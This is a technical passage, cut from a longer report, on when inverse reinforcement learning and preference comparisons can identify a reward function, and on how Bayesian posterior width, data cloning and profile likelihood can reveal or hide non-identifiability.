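where π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, and v(s) is the value of being in state s, including that bonus. Cao and colleagues prove that *any* choice of v gives exactly one reward function that explains the policy. In the three-room house there are nine rewards, one for each action in each room. The policy supplies only six independent numbers, since the probabilities in each room add up to 1. The missing three are the values of the rooms.

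A smaller case has two rooms and λ = 1. At each step, a person chooses to be in the kitchen or the hall next. Reward function A gives 1 for every step that starts in the kitchen. Reward function B gives 0.9 for every decision to be in the kitchen next, whichever room the person is in.

| Discount factor | Chance of choosing the kitchen under A | Chance of choosing the kitchen under B |
|---|---|---|
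| 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 71% |

A person with γ = 0.9 behaves the same under reward functions A and B, because B is a shaped version of A for that discount factor. A less patient person goes to the kitchen less often under A, where the reward arrives one step later, but not under B, where it arrives immediately. Observing a second person with γ = 0.5 therefore shows which reward function is right, provided both people share it.

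The general derivation takes one step. Write the formula for r(s, a) once for each demonstrator and subtract. The reward cancels, which leaves

λ log(π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s)) = γ₁E₁[v₁(S′)] − v₁(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(S′)] + v₂(s)

The left side is observable, and the right side is linear in the unknown values v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknowns. If the equations determine one demonstrator's values up to a constant, the first formula gives the reward up to a constant.

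The two demonstrators can differ in their discount factors, their environments, or both. Using a difference in discount factors requires knowing how patient each person is, which nobody observes directly. Using a difference in environments requires r(s, a) to stay the same when the transition probabilities change. That assumption would fail for the robot with the tray, because the expected reward of carrying the tray depends on the chance of a spill.

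### A rank condition for several demonstrators

Cao and colleagues state their condition in terms of all possible pairs of value functions, which makes it awkward to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a condition on the rank of a matrix. The matrix stacks one block for each action a, consisting of I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the transition matrices for that action in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

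In the two-room example, n = 2 and the required rank is 3. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 give a rank of 3, and two equal discount factors give 2. With 0.9 and 0.89 the rank is still 3, but the second person goes to the kitchen 70.9% of the time under A and 71.1% under B. An analyst would need around 200,000 observed moves to tell these two rates apart. Cao and colleagues also warn of this problem and suggest checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. They skip the smallest, which is always zero because no demonstration can reveal the constant.

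Rolland and colleagues applied the test to simulated environments. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the test requires. A 100-square grid also passed, both with two demonstrators whose moves went astray at different rates and with two who differed only in their discount factors. In each case the researchers recovered the true reward up to a constant.

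Rolland and colleagues' negative result concerns variables that nobody can influence, such as the weather. If such a variable's next value depends only on its present value, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. This is because a person who loves rain and a person who hates it take the same actions if neither can affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues point out that such variables are common in economics, where firms face demand and market prices that they do not control.

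Restricting the reward function can overcome this. In one experiment, a simulated firm chose how much to invest while its productivity fluctuated for reasons outside its control. The environment had 400 states, so the required rank was 799, but two demonstrators gave a rank of only 552. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: output, remaining capital and investment. The matrix for this restricted problem had 803 columns and full rank, and they recovered the three weights exactly. The assumption that these were the right features provided the added information.

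In practice, transition probabilities are estimated, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If every estimated table is within ε of the true one in the spectral norm (which measures the most a matrix can stretch a vector), the true matrix passes the rank test whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the margin is about 0.025. If the singular value is below the margin, the test is inconclusive.

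### Good behaviour elsewhere without an identified reward

Often the analyst wants a policy for a new environment more than the reward function. Rolland and colleagues prove a separate condition for this case. The analyst adds a hypothetical third demonstrator, acting in the new environment, to the matrix. That demonstrator's state values are n new unknowns, so the rank must rise by at least n. If it rises by exactly n, the third demonstrator would reveal nothing new about the reward, and every reward function that fits the first two leads to an optimal policy in the new environment. If it rises by more, some reward function that fits the first two leads to a worse policy there.

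One test of this used a grid where wind pushes the agent around and the agent can't influence the wind. The reward was unidentifiable, as the theorem predicts. Once there were demonstrators in four environments with different wind distributions, more demonstrators added no information, and a visibly wrong reward function still produced the optimal policy under new wind. Similarly, in the simulated firm, demonstrators who faced shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict behaviour with shocks of size 0.6.

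So a failed identifiability test may not matter for a given use. But to apply the condition, the analyst must know the new environment's transition probabilities in advance, and the guarantee holds only for that environment.

### Deadlines

A single demonstrator can be enough if the task has a known deadline. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies this case in deterministic environments, where each action has one certain result. Just before the deadline, the person has no future rewards to consider, so their choices reveal immediate rewards. Their earlier choices also depend on future rewards. Observing one person at different times is therefore much like observing several people with different amounts of patience.

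This is consistent with the theorem that shaping can't be detected, because here the reward must be the same function at every time step. Shaping would go undetected only if the potential dropped to zero at the deadline, which would make the reward depend on time.

In a deterministic environment under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of an episode is proportional to the exponential of its return, so observed frequencies determine how the returns of episodes from the same start differ. To get from returns to step rewards, Kim and colleagues use a matrix with a row for each possible episode and a column for each state-action pair. With γ = 1, each entry is the number of times that pair occurs in the episode, and the rewards are identifiable if the matrix has full rank.

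Suppose a commuter must alternate between home and work, and at each step can choose only between the bus and the bicycle. Every episode of a given length that starts at home includes the same number of trips from home, so adding 5 to the reward for each of those trips and subtracting 5 for each trip from work changes all returns by the same amount. The commuter's choices can therefore reveal whether they prefer the bus, but not whether they prefer home. If the commuter may also stay at home for a step, episodes differ in how much time the commuter spends there, and the choices reveal that preference too.

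Kim and colleagues prove that this pattern is the only obstacle in deterministic environments where a person can get from any state to any other. Their test draws a graph with a node for each combination of state and action, and computes the greatest common divisor of the lengths of all its cycles. If the divisor is 1, the reward is identifiable up to a constant for any long enough deadline; otherwise, no deadline makes it so. The running time grows linearly with the number of connections in the graph. Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values should use a maze that lets the mouse stay put, since that creates a cycle of length one.

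The result can fail when transitions are random. If every action sends the person to a random state, a person who values one state 10 points above the others behaves like a person who values all states equally. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions. Kim and colleagues' requirement about cycles is sufficient if, in each state, the person also has at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

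### Choosing the environments

All these tests take the environments as given. Amin and Singh instead let the experimenter choose them. They assume that the person being observed always acts optimally and has a reward that depends only on the state.

If the experimenter can set any transition probabilities, they can identify the reward up to its zero and its unit. They first build environments in which the person chooses which of two states to stay in forever. One environment can offer many such choices at once, so a knockout tournament finds the best and worst states quickly. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. The value of α at which the person switches gives the state's position between worst and best. Halving the range of α each time finds this value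 for all states in parallel. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this takes about twenty environments in total.

Few experimenters have such power. For those who can choose only from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose picking, at each step, the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the feasible set. They prove that this greedy method needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. The exact calculation is generally intractable, so they approximate it by sampling.

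Their simulations used a grid of 100 squares in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The experimenter could only add and remove walls. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried left an error above 5 on at least one square. Walls help because they change distances. If the agent always heads for one square, a second square might also have a reward, but one that is never worth a detour. A maze that puts the first square eleven steps from the agent and the second four steps away can reveal how the two compare.

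### Hard decisions reveal more than easy ones

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies decisions made without full knowledge of the facts. In its running example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. The doctor minimises the expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

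If test results always showed for certain who was sick, every doctor would treat the sick patients and send the healthy ones home, whatever their c. No number of such decisions could reveal how a doctor weighs treating a healthy patient against sending a sick one home. When diagnoses are uncertain, a doctor who treats at a 30% probability of disease but not at 20% has a c between 0.2 and 0.3.

Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions the analyst needs. To find c within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

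log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p is the density of cases whose probability lies near c. If the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions determine c within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. When there are no uncertain cases, p is zero and the practical problem becomes a structural one.

The result partly holds if the doctor makes systematic mistakes. If the doctor ignores some information and the analyst knows which, the number of decisions needed follows the same formula. If the analyst doesn't know which, c may still be identifiable under an extra technical condition, but the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Both versions assume that the analyst knows every patient's true probability of a heart attack, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely true.

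This suggests that preference data should include cases in which the person risks one mistake to avoid another. If every question has an obvious answer, people with quite different priorities will answer alike.

### Normalisations replace data with assumptions

Economists often can't observe a second demonstrator or redesign the environment, so they usually fix the reward of one action (the anchor) in every state, which they call a normalisation. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang explains that the replacement cost is part of the model's specification, so the analyst doesn't estimate it. Once the anchor's reward is known, the policy determines the value of every state and then all the other rewards.

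*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes alternatives to the anchor assumption, such as requiring the rewards in each state to add up to zero. Each one picks a single reward function from the feasible set. Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right for behaviour in the observed environment, because the optimal policy there is the same whichever anchor and value the analyst picks, as *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) points out.

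In other cases the choice matters. Suppose the person in the two-room example has reward function A and γ = 0.9, and the analyst sets the reward for going to the hall to zero in both rooms. Unlike a known engine price, this zero is chosen for convenience and isn't evidence about the reward. B is then the only reward function that fits, and it would overestimate how often a less patient person with the same tastes goes to the kitchen, at 71% instead of 62%.

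*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a normalisation that does add evidence. The method estimates the average reward in each state from a second data set of states and realised outcomes, drawn from a population with the same reward function and policy. This could work for a firm that records its profits. It is less useful when the reward represents how good a person thinks an outcome is, because nobody has a record of that.

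Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) relies on a different assumption. It trains a network to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of an imitator, and gives the network's score the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here, g is meant to capture the reward and h to absorb any shaping. According to *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a documentation page for the software package econirl, this requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, sufficiently connected states, and training that reaches its ideal end point. If g may also depend on actions, the ambiguity returns.

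Cao and colleagues tightened the connection requirement. Two states are linked if the person could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In a deterministic environment, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Cao and colleagues also say that the original condition for AIRL did not make the role of actions precise and, on some readings, was not sufficient.

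Unlike an anchor, a state-only reward is incompatible with some policies. But a policy's compatibility with a state-only reward doesn't prove that the person's true reward is state-only. In the two-room example, an analyst who assumes a state-only reward will recover A from the behaviour of the person with γ = 0.9, while an analyst who anchors the hall at zero will recover B. Both rewards fit that behaviour perfectly.

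### Larger problems and learned features

The rank tests for demonstrations need known or well-estimated transition probabilities and a list of all states. Rolland and colleagues' largest example had 400 states, far fewer than the number of possible conversations with a language model.

Recent methods relax the requirement that problems be small enough to tabulate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the demonstrator's policy by classification, then recovers a normalised reward by regression. Its theory covers general function approximators, such as neural networks, and separates the error in estimating the policy from the error in learning values. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* works from recorded data alone. Neither method removes the ambiguity, because both still need a normalisation to choose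 among the reward functions that fit the data.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* observes that the classical theory doesn't apply directly to reward models for language models, where one network scores every combination of prompt and answer. The last layer of such a network is usually a weighted sum of features. An analyst could therefore compute the rank of the feature differences between compared answers, but the network learned those features from the same comparisons.

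Suppose we train a network on the original accuracy-and-length pairs, and it learns a single feature that tracks length. The matrix has one column and a rank of 1, so the test passes. Another network might learn a single feature that tracks accuracy, and it would pass too. The two networks would then score every short, accurate answer differently. The test misses this ambiguity because it checks the weights on the learned features but not the choice of features.

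Failing the test can be just as uninformative. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's parameters but none of its scores, so the parameters are never unique. The test should instead check whether the data determine the scores.

Analysts can still run the test before training anything, using features that they define and measure themselves. If the comparisons can't separate accuracy from length when the reward is a weighted sum of features, those comparisons also can't separate the two in a network that can represent the same sums. Passing the test doesn't show that the comparisons would determine the network's reward, because the network might respond to features that nobody measured.

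## What posterior width shows and what it hides

The rank tests give a yes-or-no answer about structural identifiability, and they work only for rewards with a simple form. A Bayesian analysis seems to work for any reward. It produces a posterior over reward functions, and a wider posterior suggests that the feedback left more undetermined. But the width also depends on the prior, and some common summaries of it hide the directions that the feedback can't determine.

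### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to demonstrations. They argue that demonstrations usually contain too little information to single out one reward function. In their example, an expert's action leads at random to one of three states, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. A high reward in any of the three would explain the expert's choice. An algorithm that returns one reward function has to pick one explanation, whereas a posterior can give each some probability.

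They model the human as Boltzmann-rational, with β now representing the analyst's confidence that the expert chooses well. The likelihood is the product of the model's probabilities for all the observed steps.

The analyst has to choose the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between fixed limits when the analyst has no other information. If most states probably have rewards near zero, they recommend a normal prior or a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak. For tasks with a few valuable goal states, they use a prior that favours the two ends of the scale. They also prove that when the expert's optimal policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. A rule for choosing among reward functions that fit equally well can thus be an implicit prior.

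The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. They recommend acting on the average of the samples and prove that the optimal policy for this average reward has the smallest expected loss under the posterior. In simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, their method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

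They also checked the posterior's shape in an environment with 16 states. They had generated the rewards themselves, so they could collect all those that led to the same expert behaviour. The posterior closely matched this collection, so its width measured a real spread. An analyst of human feedback can't run this check, because nobody knows the distribution from which a person's reward function came. Even so, *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) claims that the posterior's variance directly quantifies non-identifiability.

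### The prior takes over where the likelihood is flat

The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach" (quoted in Koop, Pesaran and Smith, 2011, *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*). This is true in the sense that with a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1), the posterior is well defined and algorithms can sample from it, as *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) notes. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible, but says there is "no Bayesian free lunch" because for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior.

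Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, shows how this comes about. He rewrites the parameters as two groups: φ_I, which fixes the distribution of the data, and φ_N, which has no further effect on it. The posterior is then proportional to

p(data | φ_I) × p(φ_I) × p(φ_N | φ_I)

Only the last factor contains φ_N, and it does not involve the data. So the posterior for φ_N given φ_I is the same as the prior for φ_N given φ_I. As data accumulate, the posterior for φ_I narrows to a point, and the posterior for φ_N approaches its conditional prior at that point.

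In the accuracy-and-length example, φ_I is the sum θ₁ + θ₂, and φ_N can be the difference θ₁ − θ₂.

### The width of each weight in the running example

The following numbers come from a calculation for this example, not from a published study. Suppose that the two features always differ by the same amount, d = 1, and that the true weights add up to 2. Give each weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and approximate the likelihood by a normal curve. The precision matrix of the posterior, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix, is then

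I + k·11ᵀ

where **1** is the column vector (1, 1) and k grows in proportion to the number of pairs. About 940 pairs give k = 99. The table shows standard deviations, except in the column for the log-determinant, which the next part explains along with the mean-field approximation.

| Pairs | θ₁ | θ₁ + θ₂ | θ₁ − θ₂ | Log-determinant of the covariance | θ₁ in a mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
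| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 94 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 1.41 | −3.0 | 0.30 |
| 940 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 | −5.3 | 0.10 |
| 9,400 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.41 | −7.6 | 0.03 |

The standard deviation of θ₁ − θ₂ stays at its prior value however many pairs the analyst collects. The standard deviation of θ₁ falls from 1 to 0.71 but no further, while the mean of θ₁ moves from 0 to about 1. The comparisons reveal only the sum of the two weights, and the prior determines how that sum is split between them. If two independent weights with these priors add up to 2, each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. An analyst who looked only at θ₁ might wrongly conclude that the comparisons had revealed something about accuracy in particular.

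Koop and colleagues derive the general limit for a regression in which two predictors always move together. When the predictors are equal, the posterior precision of each coefficient approaches the sum of the two coefficients' prior precisions. Here that sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.71. If the analyst had instead given θ₂, the weight on length, a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior standard deviation of θ₁, the weight on accuracy, would fall to 0.10. That narrow posterior is reasonable if the analyst really knows how much the annotator cares about length, but it is arbitrary if the analyst chose 0.1 for convenience.

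Even the difference can appear to become better known. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 for θ₁ and 3 for θ₂. Before any data, the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16. Once the sum is known to be 2, the mean is −1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.90. The analyst would report that length probably matters more than accuracy, with mean weights of 1.8 and 0.2, although the comparisons contain no evidence for this. Length gets most of the sum only because the prior is wider for θ₂. An analyst can create such a prior by giving every weight the same prior but forgetting to put the features on a common scale.

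Gustafson calls this indirect learning, and it isn't always arbitrary. If the analyst knows both weights are positive, learning that they add up to 2 shows that neither exceeds 2. With uniform priors from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of θ₁ would drop from 2.9 to 0.6. The new upper limit is a real finding, given the assumption about signs, but every split of the 2 between the weights is still equally probable.

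### Posteriors that look too good

An unbounded flat prior at least makes the problem visible, because the posterior is improper. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) restates that a posterior is proper only if the identified part has a proper posterior and the rest has a proper prior given the identified part. Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying an unbounded flat prior when the analyst doesn't want to set a maximum reward, but this prior fails the condition. Adding a constant to every state's reward leaves the expert's choice probabilities unchanged, so neither the data nor the prior would limit that constant.

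A proper prior removes this warning sign. In *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), an exchange on a statistics blog, Liza Semenova describes a model in which two parameters affect the data only through their product. She gave both parameters a uniform prior from 0 to 10 and fitted the model in Stan, which converged well without warnings. Good convergence means that the algorithm has sampled the posterior correctly, which it can do even when the data don't determine the parameters.

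The log-determinant of the covariance matrix is a popular single measure of posterior contraction, the narrowing of the posterior as data are added. It reflects the posterior's overall volume and equals the sum of the logarithms of the variances along the posterior's main axes. In the example, the variance is 1/(1 + 2k) along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). As data arrive, the first logarithm falls without limit and the second stays at 0, so their sum also falls without limit. An analyst who saw it drop from 0 to −3.0, −5.3 and −7.6 might think the ambiguity was disappearing. Listing the variance along each axis would avoid this mistake.

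A mean-field approximation distorts the posterior more. It replaces the posterior with a distribution that treats the weights as independent, which makes the computation much easier when there are many weights. In the example, the posterior forms a narrow ridge along the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, with a correlation of −0.99 between the two weights. The usual fitting method strongly penalises an approximation for giving probability to places where the true posterior has almost none. A distribution with independent weights can't tilt to follow the ridge, so it shrinks until it fits inside.

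For a normal posterior, the fitted variance of θ₁ is 1/(1 + k), the variance it would have if the analyst already knew θ₂. With 940 pairs, the approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.71 for θ₁, and 0.14 instead of 1.41 for θ₁ − θ₂. The probability that the annotator dislikes accuracy is 8% under the true posterior but practically zero under the approximation. More data make the error worse, because the approximate width keeps falling and the true one does not.

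The error depends on how the analyst parameterizes the reward. If the parameters were θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂, the mean-field approximation would be exact, because those two are independent in the posterior. But an analyst with dozens of correlated features rarely knows the right combinations beforehand. Bou and colleagues track contraction by the log-determinant of a mean-field approximation. In the running example, this would fall to −9.2, while the true value is −5.3.

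### Width against sample size

Several diagnostics examine how the posterior changes rather than how wide it is. To compare them, consider two sets of 1,000 pairs with d = 1. In the first, accuracy and length always move together. In the second, ten pairs separate the two, and the annotator weights both features equally. The results are again calculated for the example, with the same priors and normal approximation.

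| Standard deviation of θ₁ − θ₂ | No separating pairs | Ten separating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| With 1,000 pairs | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| With 10,000 pairs from the same source | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| With 1,000 pairs and a prior three times as wide | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| With each of the 1,000 pairs counted ten times | 1.41 | 0.20 |

When data determine a parameter, its posterior standard deviation eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Koop and colleagues use this as a test that needs no new human data. The analyst picks plausible parameter values, simulates a large data set from the model, fits the model to larger and larger subsets, and plots the standard deviation at each size. For preference data, this would mean simulating an annotator's choices on comparisons like those in the real data set.

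The test was tried on a small economic model with one parameter that has no effect on the data. As the number of observations rose from 10 to 10,000, the posterior variance of an identified parameter fell from 0.101 to 0.00003, while the unidentified parameter's fell only from 0.516 to 0.411. The unidentified parameter's prior variance was 1, so its posterior was narrower than its prior even with ten observations. This narrowing came from the model's limits on which combinations of parameters are allowed.

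In a second model, the data determine only a combination of two parameters. The variance of one of them still fell from 0.059 to 0.009, a factor of six or seven, because the combination and the allowed ranges together limit its value. An analyst who checked only whether the posterior was shrinking would have called this parameter identified. The variance of an identified parameter in the same model fell from 0.027 to 0.00009, a factor of about 300.

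A slow rate doesn't always indicate a structural failure. In the 2013 published version of their paper, Koop and colleagues add that the precision of weakly identified parameters also grows more slowly than the sample. If only one pair in a million separated accuracy from length, a simulation with 100,000 pairs would probably include none, and the width would stay at 1.41. The test also applies only near the parameter values used in the simulation, so the analyst should repeat it at other values. Even when the width shrinks at the right rate, the posterior may be centering on the wrong reward function if the model of the human is wrong.

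### Comparing the posterior with the prior

A simpler check is to compare the posterior with the prior. Semenova describes a version that classifies a parameter as weakly identifiable if the two distributions overlap by more than 35%. In the running example with 940 pairs, the overlap is about 54% for θ₁, 6% for θ₁ + θ₂ and 100% for θ₁ − θ₂. The result is clear only for the sum and the difference, so the analyst has to check combinations of weights as well as single weights. If the posterior is normal, a standard eigenvalue calculation finds the combinations whose variance has shrunk least relative to the prior.

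Semenova lists further problems with using the overlap between prior and posterior. Researchers have used the 35% threshold only with uniform priors, and it would be hard to adapt to others. The posterior for an unidentified parameter can differ from its prior, as it does for θ₁. An identified parameter can also have a large overlap if an informative prior was right and the data confirmed it. The overlap also doesn't distinguish structural from practical non-identifiability, since a shortage of relevant data also leaves the posterior close to the prior.

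Koop and colleagues, building on Poirier's work, recommend a more careful comparison. The analyst takes the conditional prior of the suspect parameter given the other parameters and averages it over the posterior for those others. If the data inform the suspect parameter only through the others, this average is identical to the suspect parameter's posterior. In the example, averaging the conditional prior of θ₁ given θ₁ + θ₂ produces a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71. This matches the posterior for θ₁, which shows that the apparent learning about accuracy came from the sum and the prior.

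As Koop and colleagues point out, this works only if the data identify the other parameters. Suppose the analyst uses θ₂ instead of the sum. The prior treats the weights as independent, so the averaged conditional prior for θ₁ is the same as its original prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior differs from this, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the comparisons determine θ₁. To use the method safely, the analyst must already know which combinations of weights are identified, which is often what is in doubt.

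### Changing the prior

Another option is to repeat the analysis with a different prior. In the example, tripling the scale of both priors triples the standard deviation of θ₁ − θ₂ from 1.41 to 4.24, while that of θ₁ + θ₂ stays at 0.10. When ten pairs separate the features, the same change raises the standard deviation of θ₁ − θ₂ only from 0.58 to 0.63. Moving the prior's mean is also informative, because the posterior mean moves by the full amount in a flat direction but by only a sixth of that amount with the ten pairs.

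Strong sensitivity to the prior does not prove a structural failure, though. Gustafson simulated a study of 2,000 people with two imperfect tests for exposure to a risk. The model has five unknowns (the share of people exposed and two error rates for each test), but the test results supply only three independent frequencies, so the model is not identified. Splitting the population into two groups with different exposure rates gives six frequencies for six unknowns, which is enough to identify the model.

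When the groups' exposure rates differed by seven percentage points, the identified model still depended heavily on the prior. Its typical error in estimating the overall exposure rate was 0.064 with flat priors and 0.021 with a rough prior under which both tests were probably good but imperfect. The unidentified model did about as well with that rough prior (0.019). Gustafson concludes that a reasonable prior mattered more than identifiability in this case.

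His other simulations show the risk of relying on the prior. When he gave the tests different true error rates and lowered the true exposure rate, the unidentified model's 80% intervals with that same prior averaged only 0.11 wide and contained the true exposure rate just 4% of the time. With a second prior that also described the tests as good, they contained it 91% of the time. Even the identified model's intervals, with flat priors, contained it only 23% of the time. The narrow intervals reflected confidence in the prior, and an analyst with real data could not have checked them against the true value.

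Andrew Gelman suggests in the same blog discussion that strict definitions of identification may not be useful to Bayesians. He argues that every parameter is at least slightly identified with proper priors, and that none is completely identified with finite data. He would rather have tools that measure how much the prior affects the conclusions. Such tools may well be enough for deciding whether to trust an inferred reward function today, but an analyst deciding whether to pay for more comparisons of the same kind also needs to know whether the prior's influence would fade.

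### Data cloning

Analysts can answer that question without new data or a simulation by using data cloning. Semenova, citing a 2010 paper by Lele and colleagues, describes it as a way to get maximum-likelihood estimates for complex models from Bayesian inference. The analyst copies every observation K times, treats the copies as independent, and fits the model again. If the data determine a parameter, its posterior variance should fall to about 1/K of the original value; otherwise, it falls by less.

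With K = 10, the variance of θ₁ in the first data set falls by only 0.5%, and the variance of θ₁ − θ₂ doesn't change. In the data set with ten separating pairs, the variance of θ₁ − θ₂ drops to 12% of its original value, close to the expected 10%. Cloning can distinguish a structural failure from a practical one because it multiplies every singular value of the comparison matrix by √K, so small singular values grow and zeros stay zero. The cloned posterior is much too narrow to use for anything else, since the analyst has only one real copy of the data.

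Copies can't add variety, however. Suppose the analyst has 100 pairs from the source where 1% of pairs separate the features. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 pairs separates them. Cloning would then indicate a structural failure, which is correct for those 100 pairs but not for the source. Semenova also says that the method was proposed for uniform priors, and that its behaviour with other priors is an open question. Normal priors cause no trouble in the running example, because enough copies outweigh them in every direction the data inform.

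### Profile likelihood

The profile likelihood leaves out the prior. *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2012) describes how to compute it. The method fixes one parameter at some value, adjusts all the others to best fit the data, and records the likelihood. It repeats this for other values of the fixed parameter and plots the results. The values whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum form a confidence interval. For 95% confidence, twice the drop in log-likelihood from the maximum must be less than 3.84.

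Raue and colleagues distinguish three shapes of the profile likelihood. A completely flat profile indicates structural non-identifiability. A profile that has a peak but levels off on one or both sides indicates practical non-identifiability. If the profile keeps falling quickly enough on both sides of its peak, the parameter is identified.

In the running example, the profile for θ₁ is flat because every value of θ₁ fits the data equally well when θ₂ = 2 − θ₁. The flat profile shows that the data don't determine θ₁, which was not apparent from the posterior width of 0.71. With ten separating pairs, the profile for θ₁ − θ₂ has a peak, and the 95% interval extends about 1.2 on either side. Raue and colleagues would count the difference as identified because the interval is finite, but the interval may be too wide to show whether the annotator cares more about accuracy or length.

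Raue and colleagues compared profiles with MCMC samples on a model of how a hormone binds to cells. The first data set left four of the nine parameters of interest structurally unidentified and two practically unidentified. To get a proper posterior, they restricted every parameter to a range from 0.00001 to 100,000. For one practically unidentified parameter, the best-fitting value was about 0.016, but most of the samples were above 1. The likelihood there was lower but flat, and the flat region covered so much of the allowed range that it held most of the probability. Further measurements put the parameter at about 0.033, which meant that the original peak had been roughly right and most of the samples had been at least 30 times too high.

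They recommend computing profiles first, collecting data to fix any identifiability failure, and only then sampling the posterior. In this case, the profiles took about five minutes and the samples took 18.5 hours. But a profile covers only one quantity at a time. The profiles for θ₁ and θ₂ are both flat, so someone who plotted only those two would miss that the data determine their sum precisely. Profiles also leave out real prior knowledge, such as good evidence about how much an annotator cares about length.

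### Unanimous choices

Suppose an annotator compares the same kind of pair 100 times and picks the more accurate answer every time. Let w be the reward gap, with β = 1. The likelihood is σ(w)¹⁰⁰, which keeps rising as w grows, so no finite w maximizes it.

The profile likelihood rises and then levels off on the right, so the 95% interval starts at about 3.9 and has no upper limit. Raue and colleagues classify this one-sided plateau as a practical failure of identifiability. If the true gap is 5, the annotator will pick the worse answer about once in 150 choices, so a few thousand choices should give a fair estimate. But if the annotator never makes mistakes, the failure is structural. We can't tell from the 100 choices which kind of annotator made them.

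The posterior can still look normal. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior for w has a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the mean is about 11 and the standard deviation about 5. An analyst who tried only the first prior would report a precise estimate of the gap, even though the choices put no upper limit on it. A flat prior would give an improper posterior.

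Data cloning is misleading here too. A hundred copies of the data contain 10,000 unanimous choices. With the narrower prior, the variance falls only to about half its original value instead of a hundredth. The analyst would mistake this for a structural failure, even though new choices might have included the few mistakes needed to estimate the gap.

This can easily happen in data sets that look large. If 1% of pairs separate accuracy from length, a sample of 100 pairs contains exactly one such pair 37% of the time, and the result is then unanimous because there is only one choice. That choice can show which weight is probably larger but can't put an upper limit on the difference. The normal approximation behind the earlier tables is also unreliable in such cases, so the analyst should count how often each option won before using it.

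### Uncertainty about the comparisons that matter

Analysts often care less about the weights than about the choices they imply. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) warns that larger models can easily produce uncertain inferences about individual parameters, but some of that uncertainty may not affect any prediction of interest. An analyst can therefore list the comparisons the reward function will be used to decide and compute the posterior for the reward gap in each. If the features of two answers differ by x and the posterior covariance of the weights is Σ, the variance of the gap is xᵀΣx.

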